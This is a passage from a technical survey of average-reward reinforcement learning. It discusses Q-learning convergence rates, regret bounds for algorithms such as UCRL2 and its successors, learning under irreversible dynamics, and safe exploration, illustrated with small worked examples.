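Without sampling noise, the residual after a block of iterations whose step sizes add up to $L$ is known to be at most about $1.6/\sqrt{L}$ times the distance to the nearest solution at the start of the block. By linear regularity, the distance at the end of the block is at most $K$ times that residual. With $L = 128K^2$, each block therefore shrinks the distance to at most about a seventh of what it was, although a single iteration may make no progress.

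Noise increases the mean squared distance by an amount proportional to the current step size. Each block shrinks the errors left by earlier blocks, so only recent noise matters, and step sizes proportional to $1/n$ give a mean squared residual of order $1/n$. Kar and colleagues also had to show that the noise can't grow too fast as the table gets larger.

The last step turns a squared residual into a bound on the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the policy gap, the smallest nonzero loss of any deterministic stationary policy. The greedy policy's loss is either zero or at least $\Delta$, so

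$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\text{loss}^2}{\Delta} \le \frac{(\text{span of the residual})^2}{\Delta}.$$

Without this step, the rate for the loss would be only $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The constants are enormous. The prefactor, the number divided by $n$, is of order

$$\frac{K^6 (1+D)^2 \log(2N)}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{where } K \ge (1+3D)\left(1+\frac{1}{\Delta}\right).$$

With a diameter of 10 and a policy gap of 0.01, $K$ is at least $31 \times 101 = 3{,}131$, and the formula gives at least $10^{25}$ times the logarithm. The explicit constants from the proof raise this to $3 \times 10^{36}$ times the logarithm. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first $10^{36}$ iterations. A computer running a billion iterations per second since the Big Bang would have completed about $4 \times 10^{26}$. The theorem also requires a first step size below $10^{-25}$, which is too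 small to change a table entry near 1 in double-precision arithmetic. Larger first steps give the same rate but may add a large constant.

Even in stay-or-move, where $K$ is only 8, the bound takes about $10^{18}$ iterations to fall below 1 when the algorithm starts from a table of zeros. The algorithm itself finds an optimal policy with its first update, which raises the value of staying in both rooms and leaves the value of moving at zero. The theorem establishes how the loss shrinks in the long run, but its constants are almost useless for predicting how long learning takes in practice.

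The $1/n$ rate is also consistent with the general lower bound of $NH/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The lower bound allows the environment to become harder as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, whereas Kar and colleagues fix the environment first. If the policy gap is as small as $\varepsilon$, their guarantee needs at least on the order of $D^8/\varepsilon^8$ iterations. Choosing step sizes that achieve the $1/n$ rate requires an upper bound on $K$. Without one, step sizes proportional to $n^{-a}$ with $a$ below 1 still give a rate of $n^{-a}$.

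### Learning from a single trajectory

Kar and colleagues leave open the convergence rate of RVI Q-learning on a single trajectory. Chen and Nanda give a rate for their simpler algorithm, which subtracts no reward rate and uses separate step sizes for each state-action pair. After $k$ steps, the mean squared error of the value differences is of order $1/k$, up to logarithmic factors. This result assumes that the behaviour policy tries every action and keeps visiting every state without following a fixed cycle, and that $T$ is a contraction in the span.

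If $T$ multiplies the span by at most $\beta$, the step size on a pair's $k$th update should be roughly $\alpha/k$ with $\alpha$ above $2/(1-\beta)$. For the machine with two crews, $\beta$ is 0.4, so $\alpha$ should be above 3.3. With $\alpha = 1$, the guaranteed rate is only $k^{-0.3}$, and halving the bound takes ten times as much data. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore requires knowing $\beta$, or at least an upper limit on it below 1. The result also doesn't cover stay-or-move, where $T$ isn't a contraction in the span.

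Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, gave the first such guarantee for all weakly communicating environments. Their method, SAVIC, uses the trajectory as a slow simulator. Each time the agent returns to a pair, the next state is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, independent of the earlier ones. SAVIC collects enough of these draws for every pair and feeds them into anchored value iteration. For small $\varepsilon$, it needs about

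$$\frac{H^2}{d\,\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, where $d$ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on the pair it visits least, and $H$ is now the span of the state-action values.

Here $1/d$ replaces the number of state-action pairs used in the simulator version. For the machine with two crews, this means 64 instead of 3. In the 11-room corridor, an agent that goes left or right at random spends less than one step in 100,000 in room 11, so $1/d$ is above 100,000 even though there are only 22 pairs.

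SAVIC first runs until the agent has left the transient states for good, then lists the states the agent keeps visiting. To set the length of this phase, it needs the expected time to leave the transient states and the expected time to visit every recurrent pair. It also needs $d$ to calculate how long collecting the samples will take, and $H$ to choose the number of iterations. All of these are likely to be unknown in an unfamiliar environment.

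In a communicating environment, an agent whose behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability keeps returning to every state-action pair, so it can count its visits and wait until every pair has enough. In a weakly communicating environment, this rule could make it wait forever. An agent that has left the lobby of the two-room environment can't tell from its data whether the lobby is unreachable or just rarely visited. If it knows that the environment is communicating, it knows it will eventually see every state again.

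This removes the need to know the waiting times and $d$ in advance. To avoid needing $H$ as well, the communicating version, SAVIC+, starts with a small number of iterations and doubles it until the estimated residual is small enough. Lee and colleagues describe it as the first model-free method for communicating environments that learns from a single trajectory without prior knowledge of such quantities. It still requires a guarantee that the environment is communicating and a list of the states and actions. If any state is transient, SAVIC+ may never stop.

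Here $N$ is the number of state-action pairs, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Data | Environment | Must know | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reduction (Zurek and Chen) | simulator | weakly communicating | upper limit on $H$ | $NH/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Anchored iteration (Lee, Bravo and Cominetti) | simulator | weakly communicating | nothing further | $NH^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
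| Q-learning, best rate only (Jiao and colleagues) | synchronous | weakly communicating | nothing further | $NH^3/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Q-learning, policy (Jiao and colleagues) | synchronous | weakly communicating | nothing further | $NH^5/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Q-learning, policy (Jin and colleagues) | synchronous | every policy mixes | nothing further | $N\tau^8/\varepsilon^8$ |
| RVI Q-learning, policy (Kar and colleagues) | synchronous | weakly communicating | upper limit on $K$ | $N/\varepsilon$ times the prefactor |
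| Q-learning, value differences (Chen and Nanda) | single trajectory | $T$ contracts in the span | upper limit on $\beta$ | $N^3/(d^2(1-\beta)^5\varepsilon^2)$ |
| SAVIC (Lee and colleagues) | single trajectory | weakly communicating | $H$, $d$ and two waiting times | $H^2/(d\,\varepsilon^2)$ |
| SAVIC+ (Lee and colleagues) | single trajectory | communicating | nothing further | $H^2/(d\,\varepsilon^2)$ |

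### When the simulator is slightly wrong

A robust method looks for a policy that does well even if the real transition probabilities differ from the simulator's by up to a given amount, in whichever way hurts the agent most. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first sample bounds for this problem under weakly communicating conditions. Their bound is $NH^2/(p^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $p$ is the simulator's smallest positive transition probability and $H$ is the span in the worst case. The method doesn't need $p$ or $H$ as inputs, because it sets the discount factor to $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ when it has $n$ samples per pair. It can measure errors in the probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rules out transitions that the simulator never makes. The errors must then also be small enough that no possible transition disappears.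 In this case, the span can grow exponentially with the number of states, and in one ten-state example with $p = 0.1$, it is at least a billion. If the worst case may instead move a share $\delta$ of the probability to any states, the span is at most $1/\delta$, and the simulated environment doesn't have to be weakly communicating. In experiments on a three-state environment, Lu and colleagues found that the error in the estimated best rate shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as their theory predicts.

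## How much reward is lost while learning?

Sample complexity counts the transitions a learner has to observe, but not the reward it gives up while observing them. An owner who tries out repair crews on a real machine pays for every poor choice. Regret measures this cost. It is the difference between what the agent would have collected by always earning the best reward rate and what it actually collected:

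$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\,\bar r_* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t.$$

Regret includes losses that the long-run average ignores, such as the output lost when the owner leaves the machine switched off for its first million steps.

### Exploring at a fixed rate

The convergence theorems for RVI Q-learning and Differential Q-learning guarantee that the greedy policy becomes optimal, but an agent that explores doesn't always follow it. In stay-or-move, an agent that picks a random action on 10% of its steps earns an average of 0.95 per step instead of 1, even with a perfect table. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time, by an average of 0.05 per step.

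To work out what an action costs, take a solution $v$ of the optimality equation and define

$$\text{gap}(s,a) = \bar r_* + v(s) - r(s,a) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The gap is zero for the best actions and positive for the others. Boone (2025) uses the cancelling argument in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* to show that the expected regret differs from the expected sum of the gaps of all the actions taken by at most the span of $v$. For the machine with two crews, the ordinary crew has a gap of 0.04. An owner who never discovers that the express crew is better therefore loses about 6,700 in reward every million steps.

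Exploring less over time helps in stay-or-move, where an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ on step $t$ loses only about 7 units of reward in the first million steps. But suppose the agent is in the 11-room corridor where failed attempts lead back to room 1, and it goes right only when it explores. To reach room 11, it would have to explore on ten steps in a row, which will probably never happen. The agent needs to direct its exploration towards actions that might be good.

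### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Suppose the machine's owner knows everything except the express crew's success probability. That crew is worth its price if the probability is above 0.86, and it has succeeded in 8 of its first 10 calls. An owner who trusts the estimate of 0.8 goes back to the ordinary crew, collects no more data on the express crew, and so never learns that its true probability is 0.9.

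An optimistic owner adds a margin of error to the estimate, say $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ calls, to get an upper limit. After 10 calls the upper limit is above 1, so the owner calls the express crew again. If the true probability is 0.9, more data will support that choice. If it is 0.8, the upper limit falls below 0.86 after about 278 calls and the owner switches. Each of these calls has a gap of 0.1, so the owner loses about 28 units of output in total during the test.

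UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to all rewards and transition probabilities at once. It works in episodes, which are stretches of time with a fixed policy, not resets of the environment. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, an episode that starts at step $t$ goes as follows:

1. For each state-action pair, the agent computes the average reward and the observed frequencies of next states from its $n$ visits so far.
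2. It treats an environment as plausible if every mean reward is within $\sqrt{7\log(2SAt/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the observed average and the errors in each pair's next-state probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)/n}$. With high probability, the true environment is among the plausible ones.
3. It finds the plausible environment with the highest achievable reward rate, along with a nearly optimal policy for it.
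4. It follows this policy until it has visited some state and taken the chosen action there as many times during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it starts a new episode.

The third step involves choosing among infinitely many plausible environments. UCRL2 does this with extended value iteration, which treats the choice of environment as part of the choice of action. For each state-action pair, it uses the highest plausible reward and moves as much probability as allowed to the next state with the highest current value, taking it from the states with the lowest values. The rest is the same as ordinary value iteration.

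The doubling rule in the fourth step keeps the agent from changing its policy too often. An agent that replanned after every step might keep turning back before it reached a distant state. The rule limits the ten-server queue, which has 88 state-action pairs, to at most about 1,450 episodes in a million steps.

### UCRL2's regret

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 in a communicating environment with diameter $D$ and rewards between 0 and 1 is at most

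$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

In the proof, the optimal average reward in the most favourable plausible environment is at least about as high as in the real one, so the agent's regret is at most roughly the amount by which that optimistic environment overstates the agent's reward. An error of $e$ in the next-state probabilities overstates the value of a step by at most about $eD$, because the values of any two states in the optimistic environment differ by at most $D$. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, $e$ is about $\sqrt{S/n}$, which sums to about $2\sqrt{Sn}$ over the $n$ visits. The total over all $SA$ pairs is largest when the agent visits them equally often, and is then of order $\sqrt{S}\cdot\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D$ gives a regret bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

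Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret of lower order than $\sqrt{DSAT}$. If $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D$ is at least $20\log_A S$ and $T$ is at least $DSA$, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some environment.

The proof constructs a problem in which one action is slightly better than many others. The problem is made of two-state blocks. In each block, one state gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, and the agent switches between them with probability $q = 4/D$ per step. One action in one of the zero-reward states raises the chance of leaving to $q + x$, which raises the reward rate by about $x/(4q)$. To detect the difference, the agent has to try each of roughly $SA$ candidates about $q/x^2$ times. If $x$ is about $\sqrt{qSA/T}$, the $T$ steps are barely enough, and an agent that misses the good action loses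 about $T x/(4q)$, which is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

With ten states, ten actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and a trillion steps, the two bounds are:

| Diameter | Regret some environment forces | UCRL2's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 million | 119 billion |
| 80 | 1.34 million | 476 billion |
| 320 | 2.68 million | 1,904 billion |

When the diameter quadruples, the lower bound doubles and the upper bound quadruples. At a diameter of 320, UCRL2's upper bound exceeds a trillion, the most the agent could lose, so it adds no information. Most of the difference between the bounds comes from their constants, 34 and 0.015. At a diameter of 20, the upper bound is 177,000 times the lower bound, and $\sqrt{DS}$ contributes a factor of only about 14 to that ratio.

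Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right dependence on $S$ and $D$. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) came closer to that bound by using observed variances to narrow the margins of error. Its version of UCRL2 has regret of order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to. This nearly matches the lower bound when each action has only a few possible outcomes.

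### Replacing the diameter with the span

UCRL2's bound uses the diameter only to limit how much better one state can be than another. The span $H$ of the optimal differential values measures this directly. Bartlett and Tewari (2009) proved in *REGAL* that the better state's value exceeds the worse state's by at most the best reward rate times the travel time from the worse state to the better one. The span is therefore at most the travel time to the most valuable state, even if the agent can never travel back.

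They illustrate this with a two-state environment where the agent can't leave the better state. Suppose the worse state gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, while the better state gives 1. The span is $0.1/0.01 = 10$, the travel time is 100 and the diameter is infinite. Their theorem requires a weakly communicating environment, but their version of the example isn't one, because the agent can also choose to stay in the worse state forever. Removing that action makes the environment weakly communicating.

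UCRL2 can't simply use the span in its bound, because the environment it plans in may have a much larger span than the real one. REGAL therefore penalises the span and chooses the plausible environment that maximises

$$\bar r_* - C \times \text{span}.$$

The right $C$ depends on how often the agent will visit each pair in the coming episode, so nobody can run this version as stated. A second version, REGAL.C, requires an upper limit $H$ on the span and considers only environments whose span is at most $H$. Its regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$. A third, REGAL.D, starts with an estimate of the episode length and doubles it when it is too low, so it needs no limit on the span. However, Fruit and colleagues later found a major flaw in its proof.

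REGAL.C is also impractical to compute. Extended value iteration can choose the most favourable probabilities separately for each state-action pair, but a limit on the span constrains all the states jointly. In 2018, Fruit, Pirotta, Lazaric and Ortner introduced a practical alternative, SCAL, which lowers any value more than $H$ above the smallest one after each iteration. SCAL has the same regret bound as REGAL.C and still needs $H$. In 2019, Zhang and Ji reached the optimal order, $\sqrt{HSAT}$, with an algorithm called EBF, but it also needs $H$ and requires solving intractable optimisation problems.

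*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first practical algorithm that achieves regret of the optimal order without being given the span. The algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates from data how much the states' values differ and keeps the values in extended value iteration consistent with these estimates. It also limits how much an optimistic choice of probabilities can add to the value of an action.

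However, its bound contains a second term, which is larger than $\sqrt{HSAT}$ until $T$ reaches $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$. That is about $10^{18}$ steps for two states, two actions and a span of 1, and $10^{70}$ steps for ten states, ten actions and a span of 10.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reduced this waiting time to $H^2S^3A$, or a million steps in the larger example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its algorithm, FOCUS, plans with the observed frequencies instead of searching for a favourable environment, and adds to each action's value a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. It also discounts future rewards, but so lightly, with $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$, that this adds at most about $2H$ to the regret.

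If the agent knows $H$, the waiting time falls to $HS^3A$, or 100,000 steps. Zamir and colleagues proved that part of this difference is unavoidable, because no algorithm can keep the extra terms in its regret bound below order $H^2SA$ without knowing the span. With a known span, these terms grow only in proportion to $H$. In deterministic environments, an agent that knows the span has regret of order $HSA$, which barely grows with time.

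| Algorithm | Order of regret | Must know $H$ | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | no | yes |
| REGAL.C | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | yes | no |
| SCAL | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | yes | yes |
| EBF | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | yes | no |
| PMEVI-DT | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | no | yes |
| FOCUS | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | no | yes |

### Posterior sampling and model-free methods

Posterior sampling uses random draws instead of optimism. The agent starts with a prior probability distribution over environments and updates it with the data. At the start of each episode, it draws one environment at random from the updated distribution and follows the best policy for it. Suppose the express crew has succeeded in 8 of 10 calls and the owner initially considered all success probabilities equally likely. The owner then draws a probability above 0.86 about 19% of the time, and calls the express crew in those episodes.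 As the data accumulate, the draws concentrate around the true value.

Most guarantees for posterior sampling cover only the average regret over environments drawn from the prior. Some also assume a single upper limit on the span across all these environments. Fruit and colleagues showed with a simple example that most continuous priors probably have no such limit, so the guarantees that assume one may not hold. Agrawal and Jia combined posterior sampling with optimism to get a high-probability guarantee. Boone and Zhang give its order as $DS\sqrt{AT}$ in one place and $S\sqrt{DAT}$ in another, so only the weaker bound, $DS\sqrt{AT}$, is safe to use, and it is the same as UCRL2's.

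Model-free methods have worse bounds. Optimistic Q-learning, which Wei and co-authors published in 2020, has a regret bound of order $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Running it 1,000 times as long reduces the bound on the average loss per step by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 for a method whose regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. UCB-AVG, by Zhang and Xie, has a bound of $S^5A^2H\sqrt{T}$ if it is given the span. This bound grows more slowly with $T$, but with ten states and ten actions it is smaller than the bound for Optimistic Q-learning only after about $10^{38}$ steps.

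### Logarithmic regret in a fixed environment

The $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound allows the environment to become harder as $T$ grows. In the ten-state example with a diameter of 20, the good action leaves the zero-reward state with probability 0.2000004 instead of 0.2. In any one communicating environment, the differences between policies are fixed, and regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Jaksch and colleagues proved that UCRL2's expected regret is at most

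$$34^2\,\frac{D^2S^2A\log T}{g}$$

plus a constant that depends on the environment, where $g$ is the difference in reward rate between the best and second-best policies.

Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found how much of this loss is unavoidable for algorithms whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of $T$ in every environment. The regret of such an algorithm is at least about $K\log T$, where $K$ depends on the environment. Another environment is "confusing" if it matches the real one wherever an optimal policy keeps returning but has different optimal policies. $K$ is the smallest sum of gaps an algorithm can incur while gathering enough evidence to rule out every confusing environment.

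Suppose the express crew's true success probability is 0.8 and the owner knows everything else. The confusing environments are those where the probability is above 0.86. Each call gives about 0.0135 units of evidence against 0.86 on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The owner needs $\log T$ units, which takes about 74 $\log T$ calls, or roughly 1,000 in the first million steps and 2,000 in the first trillion. Each call loses 0.1 of reward, so $K$ is about 7.4. The number multiplying $\log T$ in UCRL2's bound is more than ten million times as large as $K$.

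Boone's algorithm loses $K\log T$ reward, apart from terms that grow more slowly, in every communicating environment. It estimates how to gather the missing evidence while losing the least reward, and explores that way. It also has to keep visiting every region where an optimal policy could settle. In stay-or-move with noisy rewards, the agent must spend more than about $\log T$ steps in each room, but by staying a long time on each visit, it can keep the reward lost by moving much smaller than $\log T$.

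The result applies only to the long run, and the algorithm is hard to use in practice. Boone and Maillard proved that their bound is computationally hard to evaluate in general. $K$ can also jump when the environment changes slightly, so Boone had to smooth the problem before estimating $K$ from data.

### The regret of exploration

An agent with logarithmic regret can still make bad decisions for long stretches. UCRL2's margins of error contain $\log t$, so they slowly widen for an action the agent has stopped taking, until that action looks worth trying again. Suppose the owner has called the inferior express crew 1,000 times in the first million steps and is about to test it once more. Under the doubling rule, the test lasts for another 1,000 calls, even if early results suggest that the crew is inferior. This test takes about 9,000 steps and loses about 100 units of output, and the next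 one is twice as long.

Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, measure how badly an agent does during these tests. Let $t_i$ be the $i$th time the agent drops a policy that is optimal from its current state for one that may take inferior actions. The regret of exploration is

$$\text{RegExp}(T) = \limsup_{i\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{regret from step } t_i \text{ to step } t_i + T\big].$$

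They proved that for algorithms with the doubling rule, including UCRL2, REGAL, SCAL and PMEVI-DT, this quantity grows linearly with $T$ in environments where exploration must continue forever and every policy keeps visiting every state. Linear growth is the worst possible growth rate for any algorithm.

Their remedy changes only the rule for ending an episode. The agent ends an episode when a visit count exceeds $1 + f(t)$ times its value at the start of the episode, rather than when the count doubles. The function $f(t)$ shrinks towards zero. With $f(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the owner in the example would reconsider after two calls instead of 1,000. Inferior actions have only about $\log t$ visits by step $t$, so eventually one more visit to such an action is enough to end the episode.

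Boone and Gaujal applied this rule to KLUCRL, a relative of UCRL2 that measures errors in the probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This reduced the regret of exploration from linear in $T$ to logarithmic and left the general bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT\log T}$ unchanged. The total regret in a fixed environment is at most of order $\log T \log\log T$. In their simulations, the periods of bad decisions were much shorter over moderate numbers of steps, a range the theory doesn't cover. The logarithmic guarantees require either that every action can lead to every state, or that the agent knows in advance which transitions are possible.

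## What happens when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Regret bounds such as UCRL2's hold because an agent in a communicating environment can recover from a bad decision. It loses some reward, but it can return to the state where it made the decision and choose better. If the environment isn't weakly communicating, a single action can leave the agent permanently unable to achieve the best reward rate, and no learning algorithm can guarantee avoiding that action.

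### Two locked doors

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors, each of which locks behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room that gives 0, as does the hallway. Consider two environments that differ only in which door leads to which room.

Until the agent opens a door, it sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves in the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it eventually goes left and $q$ the probability that it eventually goes right. Its expected reward rate is $p$ if the left room is the good one and $q$ if the right room is, while the best rate is 1 either way. Since $p + q$ is at most 1, its average loss over the two environments is

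$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12(1-q) = 1 - \frac{p+q}{2} \ge \frac12.$$

Any strategy, including one that uses memory or randomness, therefore loses at least half in at least one of the environments. With ten doors and one good room, the average loss is at least 9/10.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove this for a hallway that the agent has to leave at once. The agent visits the hallway only once, so it cannot learn which action is right there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this problem "Heaven or Hell". A learner with a simulator can avoid it by sampling both doors before choosing, which is why Zurek and Chen could give a sample bound for multichain environments.

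An algorithm can still guarantee the best reward rate within the part of the environment where the agent ends up. Once a door has locked, the agent can treat the room as its whole environment, and the earlier guarantees apply there. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in the bad room counts as a success by this standard, because every action there is equally good.

The guarantee is also weak because exploration affects where the agent ends up. Suppose an intact rover earns 0.8 per step if it drives carefully. If it drives fast, it earns 1 but has a 1% chance of breaking a sensor at each step, and a rover with a broken sensor earns 0.5 per step forever. Driving carefully therefore gives an intact rover the best long-run average. An agent that explores by driving fast on 5% of its steps will break the sensor after 2,000 steps on average. It can then learn to earn 0.5 per step, which is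 enough to satisfy the guarantee.

### States that the agent can never reach

Unreachable states, like those in Mountain Car and Breakout, can also keep an environment from being weakly communicating, even if the agent never faces an irreversible choice. In Taxi, another standard test problem, a state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. Fruit and colleagues found that 100 of its 500 states cannot be reached from any starting configuration.

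These states cause standard optimism to fail. UCRL2 assumes that a state it has never visited gives the highest possible reward. However often the agent has tried an action without reaching that state, a small probability of reaching it remains plausible. The long-run average reward does not depend on how long the agent takes to get there, so the most favourable plausible environment always has the highest possible reward rate. The agent keeps trying to reach the unreachable state, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

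Ignoring all unvisited states would be no better, because the agent might never discover the good ones it can reach. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, ignores them selectively. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it rules out transitions from a state-action pair to unvisited states once the agent has tried that pair more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$. With 100 state-action pairs, this threshold is 100 tries after a million steps and 1,000 after 100 million. Because the threshold rises, the agent reconsiders these transitions from time to time, in case they are possible but rare.

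If the agent starts in the communicating part of the environment, TUCRL's regret is of order

$$D_C\sqrt{\Gamma S_C A T} + D_C^2 S^3 A,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $D_C$, $S_C$ and $\Gamma$ are the diameter, the number of states and the largest number of next states per action, all for the communicating part alone. The result also covers multichain environments if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This condition excludes the two doors.

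In the Taxi experiment, UCRL2's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned to perform well. When Fruit and colleagues removed the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed similarly. But TUCRL's periodic reconsideration adds regret. In a three-state test with an unreachable state, its regret kept jumping and grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. SCAL, which is given an upper limit on the span, seemed to reach logarithmic growth.

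Fruit and colleagues proved that an algorithm without such knowledge faces a trade-off. In their example, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 per step, or a gamble that earns 0 but has probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching a state where it can earn 1 per step from then on. The safe action is best if $\varepsilon$ is zero, but otherwise the agent should gamble until it succeeds.

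Suppose an algorithm keeps its regret below $\log T$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Each gamble loses 0.5, so it can gamble only about $2\log T$ times in $T$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is actually 0.01, the agent needs 100 gambles on average to reach the better state. At this rate, 100 gambles would take $e^{50}$ steps, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the agent would lose at least half a unit of reward on each step. The diameter is $1/\varepsilon$, so the wait grows exponentially with the diameter. An algorithm that finds the better state in a reasonable time must therefore give up logarithmic regret when that state is unreachable. Fruit and colleagues consider this the better choice.

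### Two equations for multichain environments

A planner that knows the rover's environment has a different problem, because the optimality equation has no solution with a single reward rate $\bar r$. In the broken state, the equation gives $\bar r = 0.5$. For careful driving in the intact state, it then requires $v(\text{intact}) \ge 0.8 - 0.5 + v(\text{intact})$, which is impossible.

In a multichain environment, each state needs its own best rate $\bar r(s)$, and there are two nested equations:

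$$\bar r(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar r(s'),$$

$$v(s) = \max_{a \in A_*(s)} \Big[r(s,a) - \bar r(s) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The set $A_*(s)$ contains the actions that achieve the maximum in the first equation, meaning those that don't reduce the best rate still available. For the intact rover, fast driving would reduce that rate from 0.8 to $0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.797$, so $A_*(s)$ excludes it, even though it earns more reward in the short run.

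The first equation doesn't determine the rate, since any value of $\bar r(\text{intact})$ from 0.5 upwards satisfies it. The second equation gives the value 0.8. If careful driving earned only 0.4, the best rate would be 0.5 in both states, and fast driving would be the better choice under the second equation. The rover would then earn an extra 0.5 per step for an average of 100 steps before breaking the sensor, so being intact would be worth 50 units of reward.

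### Learning in multichain environments

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) shows how to learn the best rates without estimating transition probabilities. The method first divides the environment into groups of states, using a procedure due to Bather. This procedure finds the groups that no action leads out of and within which the agent can get from any state to any other. It sets them aside, together with the states from which every policy is certain to reach one of these groups. It then deletes every action that could lead outside the remaining states and repeats the search. For the rover, the first group is the broken state. The second is the intact state, with careful driving as its only remaining action.

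RVI Q-learning then estimates the best rate within each group, here 0.5 and 0.8. A second learning process treats each group as a single state and learns whether to stay or leave. Staying gives a one-off reward equal to the group's estimated rate, and leaving uses one of the deleted actions. For the intact rover, staying is worth 0.8 and driving fast once is worth 0.797, so it stays. Yu and Heidt proved that the estimated rates converge to the best rate from each starting state, and that the algorithm's policies eventually achieve these rates.

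This is consistent with the two-door argument because the algorithm needs more information than an agent in the hallway has. It must know which states each action can lead to and receive data from every relevant part of the environment. In the two-door example, it would know which room is behind each door, but if the rooms' rewards are unknown, it would still need data from both. That data may have to come from a simulator or from several agents, some of which end up in the bad room.

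The basic algorithm can also waste reward before the agent settles down. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the agent loses reward by taking a shortcut to an exit, although a longer route would have earned 2 units. This loss can be arbitrarily large without affecting the long-run average. They also give two extensions that consistently wasted less reward in their experiments.

A policy gradient method instead changes the policy in small steps that increase its reward rate. The rate can jump when the probability of an action falls to zero, as in the example where the agent couldn't tell the rooms apart. Lee and Ryu avoid these jumps by giving every action a probability of at least $\alpha$. Their method compares actions by their differential values in states that the agent keeps revisiting, and by the reward rates that follow them in transient states. If a simulator provides the data, the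 method learns to choose the good door in the hallway with probability $1-\alpha$.

With exact calculations, the loss relative to the best policy of this kind is at most of order $1/k$ after $k$ iterations. With simulator data instead, the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of that policy grows as $1/\varepsilon^{13}$, or as $1/\varepsilon^6$ if the step sizes increase and depend on a constant of the environment.

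But the best policy of this kind can be much worse than the best policy overall. A rover that always has some chance of driving fast will eventually break its sensor, so every allowed policy earns 0.5, however small $\alpha$ is. Every policy the method could produce therefore satisfies the guarantee. Lee and Ryu claim optimality only among policies that give every action a positive probability. They tested the method on two problems where the best allowed rate approaches the true optimum as $\alpha$ shrinks. In one of them, Toll Collector, the optimum is 1, and the best allowed rate is 0.82 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.998 for $\alpha = 0.001$.

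### Keeping a way back

An agent could avoid traps by exploring only where it can probably return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a policy $\delta$-safe if an agent told at a random time to return home can do so with probability at least $\delta$. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the environment, represented as a probability distribution over possible environments.

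A list of safe actions can't replace this definition, because the risk depends on how often the agent takes an action. If a broken sensor prevents the rover from getting home and $\delta$ is 0.8, the rover can drive fast for 22 steps but not for 23. The agent must also know how to return. If one of two paths leads home and the other is a trap, an agent that can't tell which is which isn't safe, even though a way back exists.

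Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. As a result, it never overestimates the chance of getting home, but it may reject some safe policies.

They tested the algorithm in a simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where a rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) in 15,000 steps:

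| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
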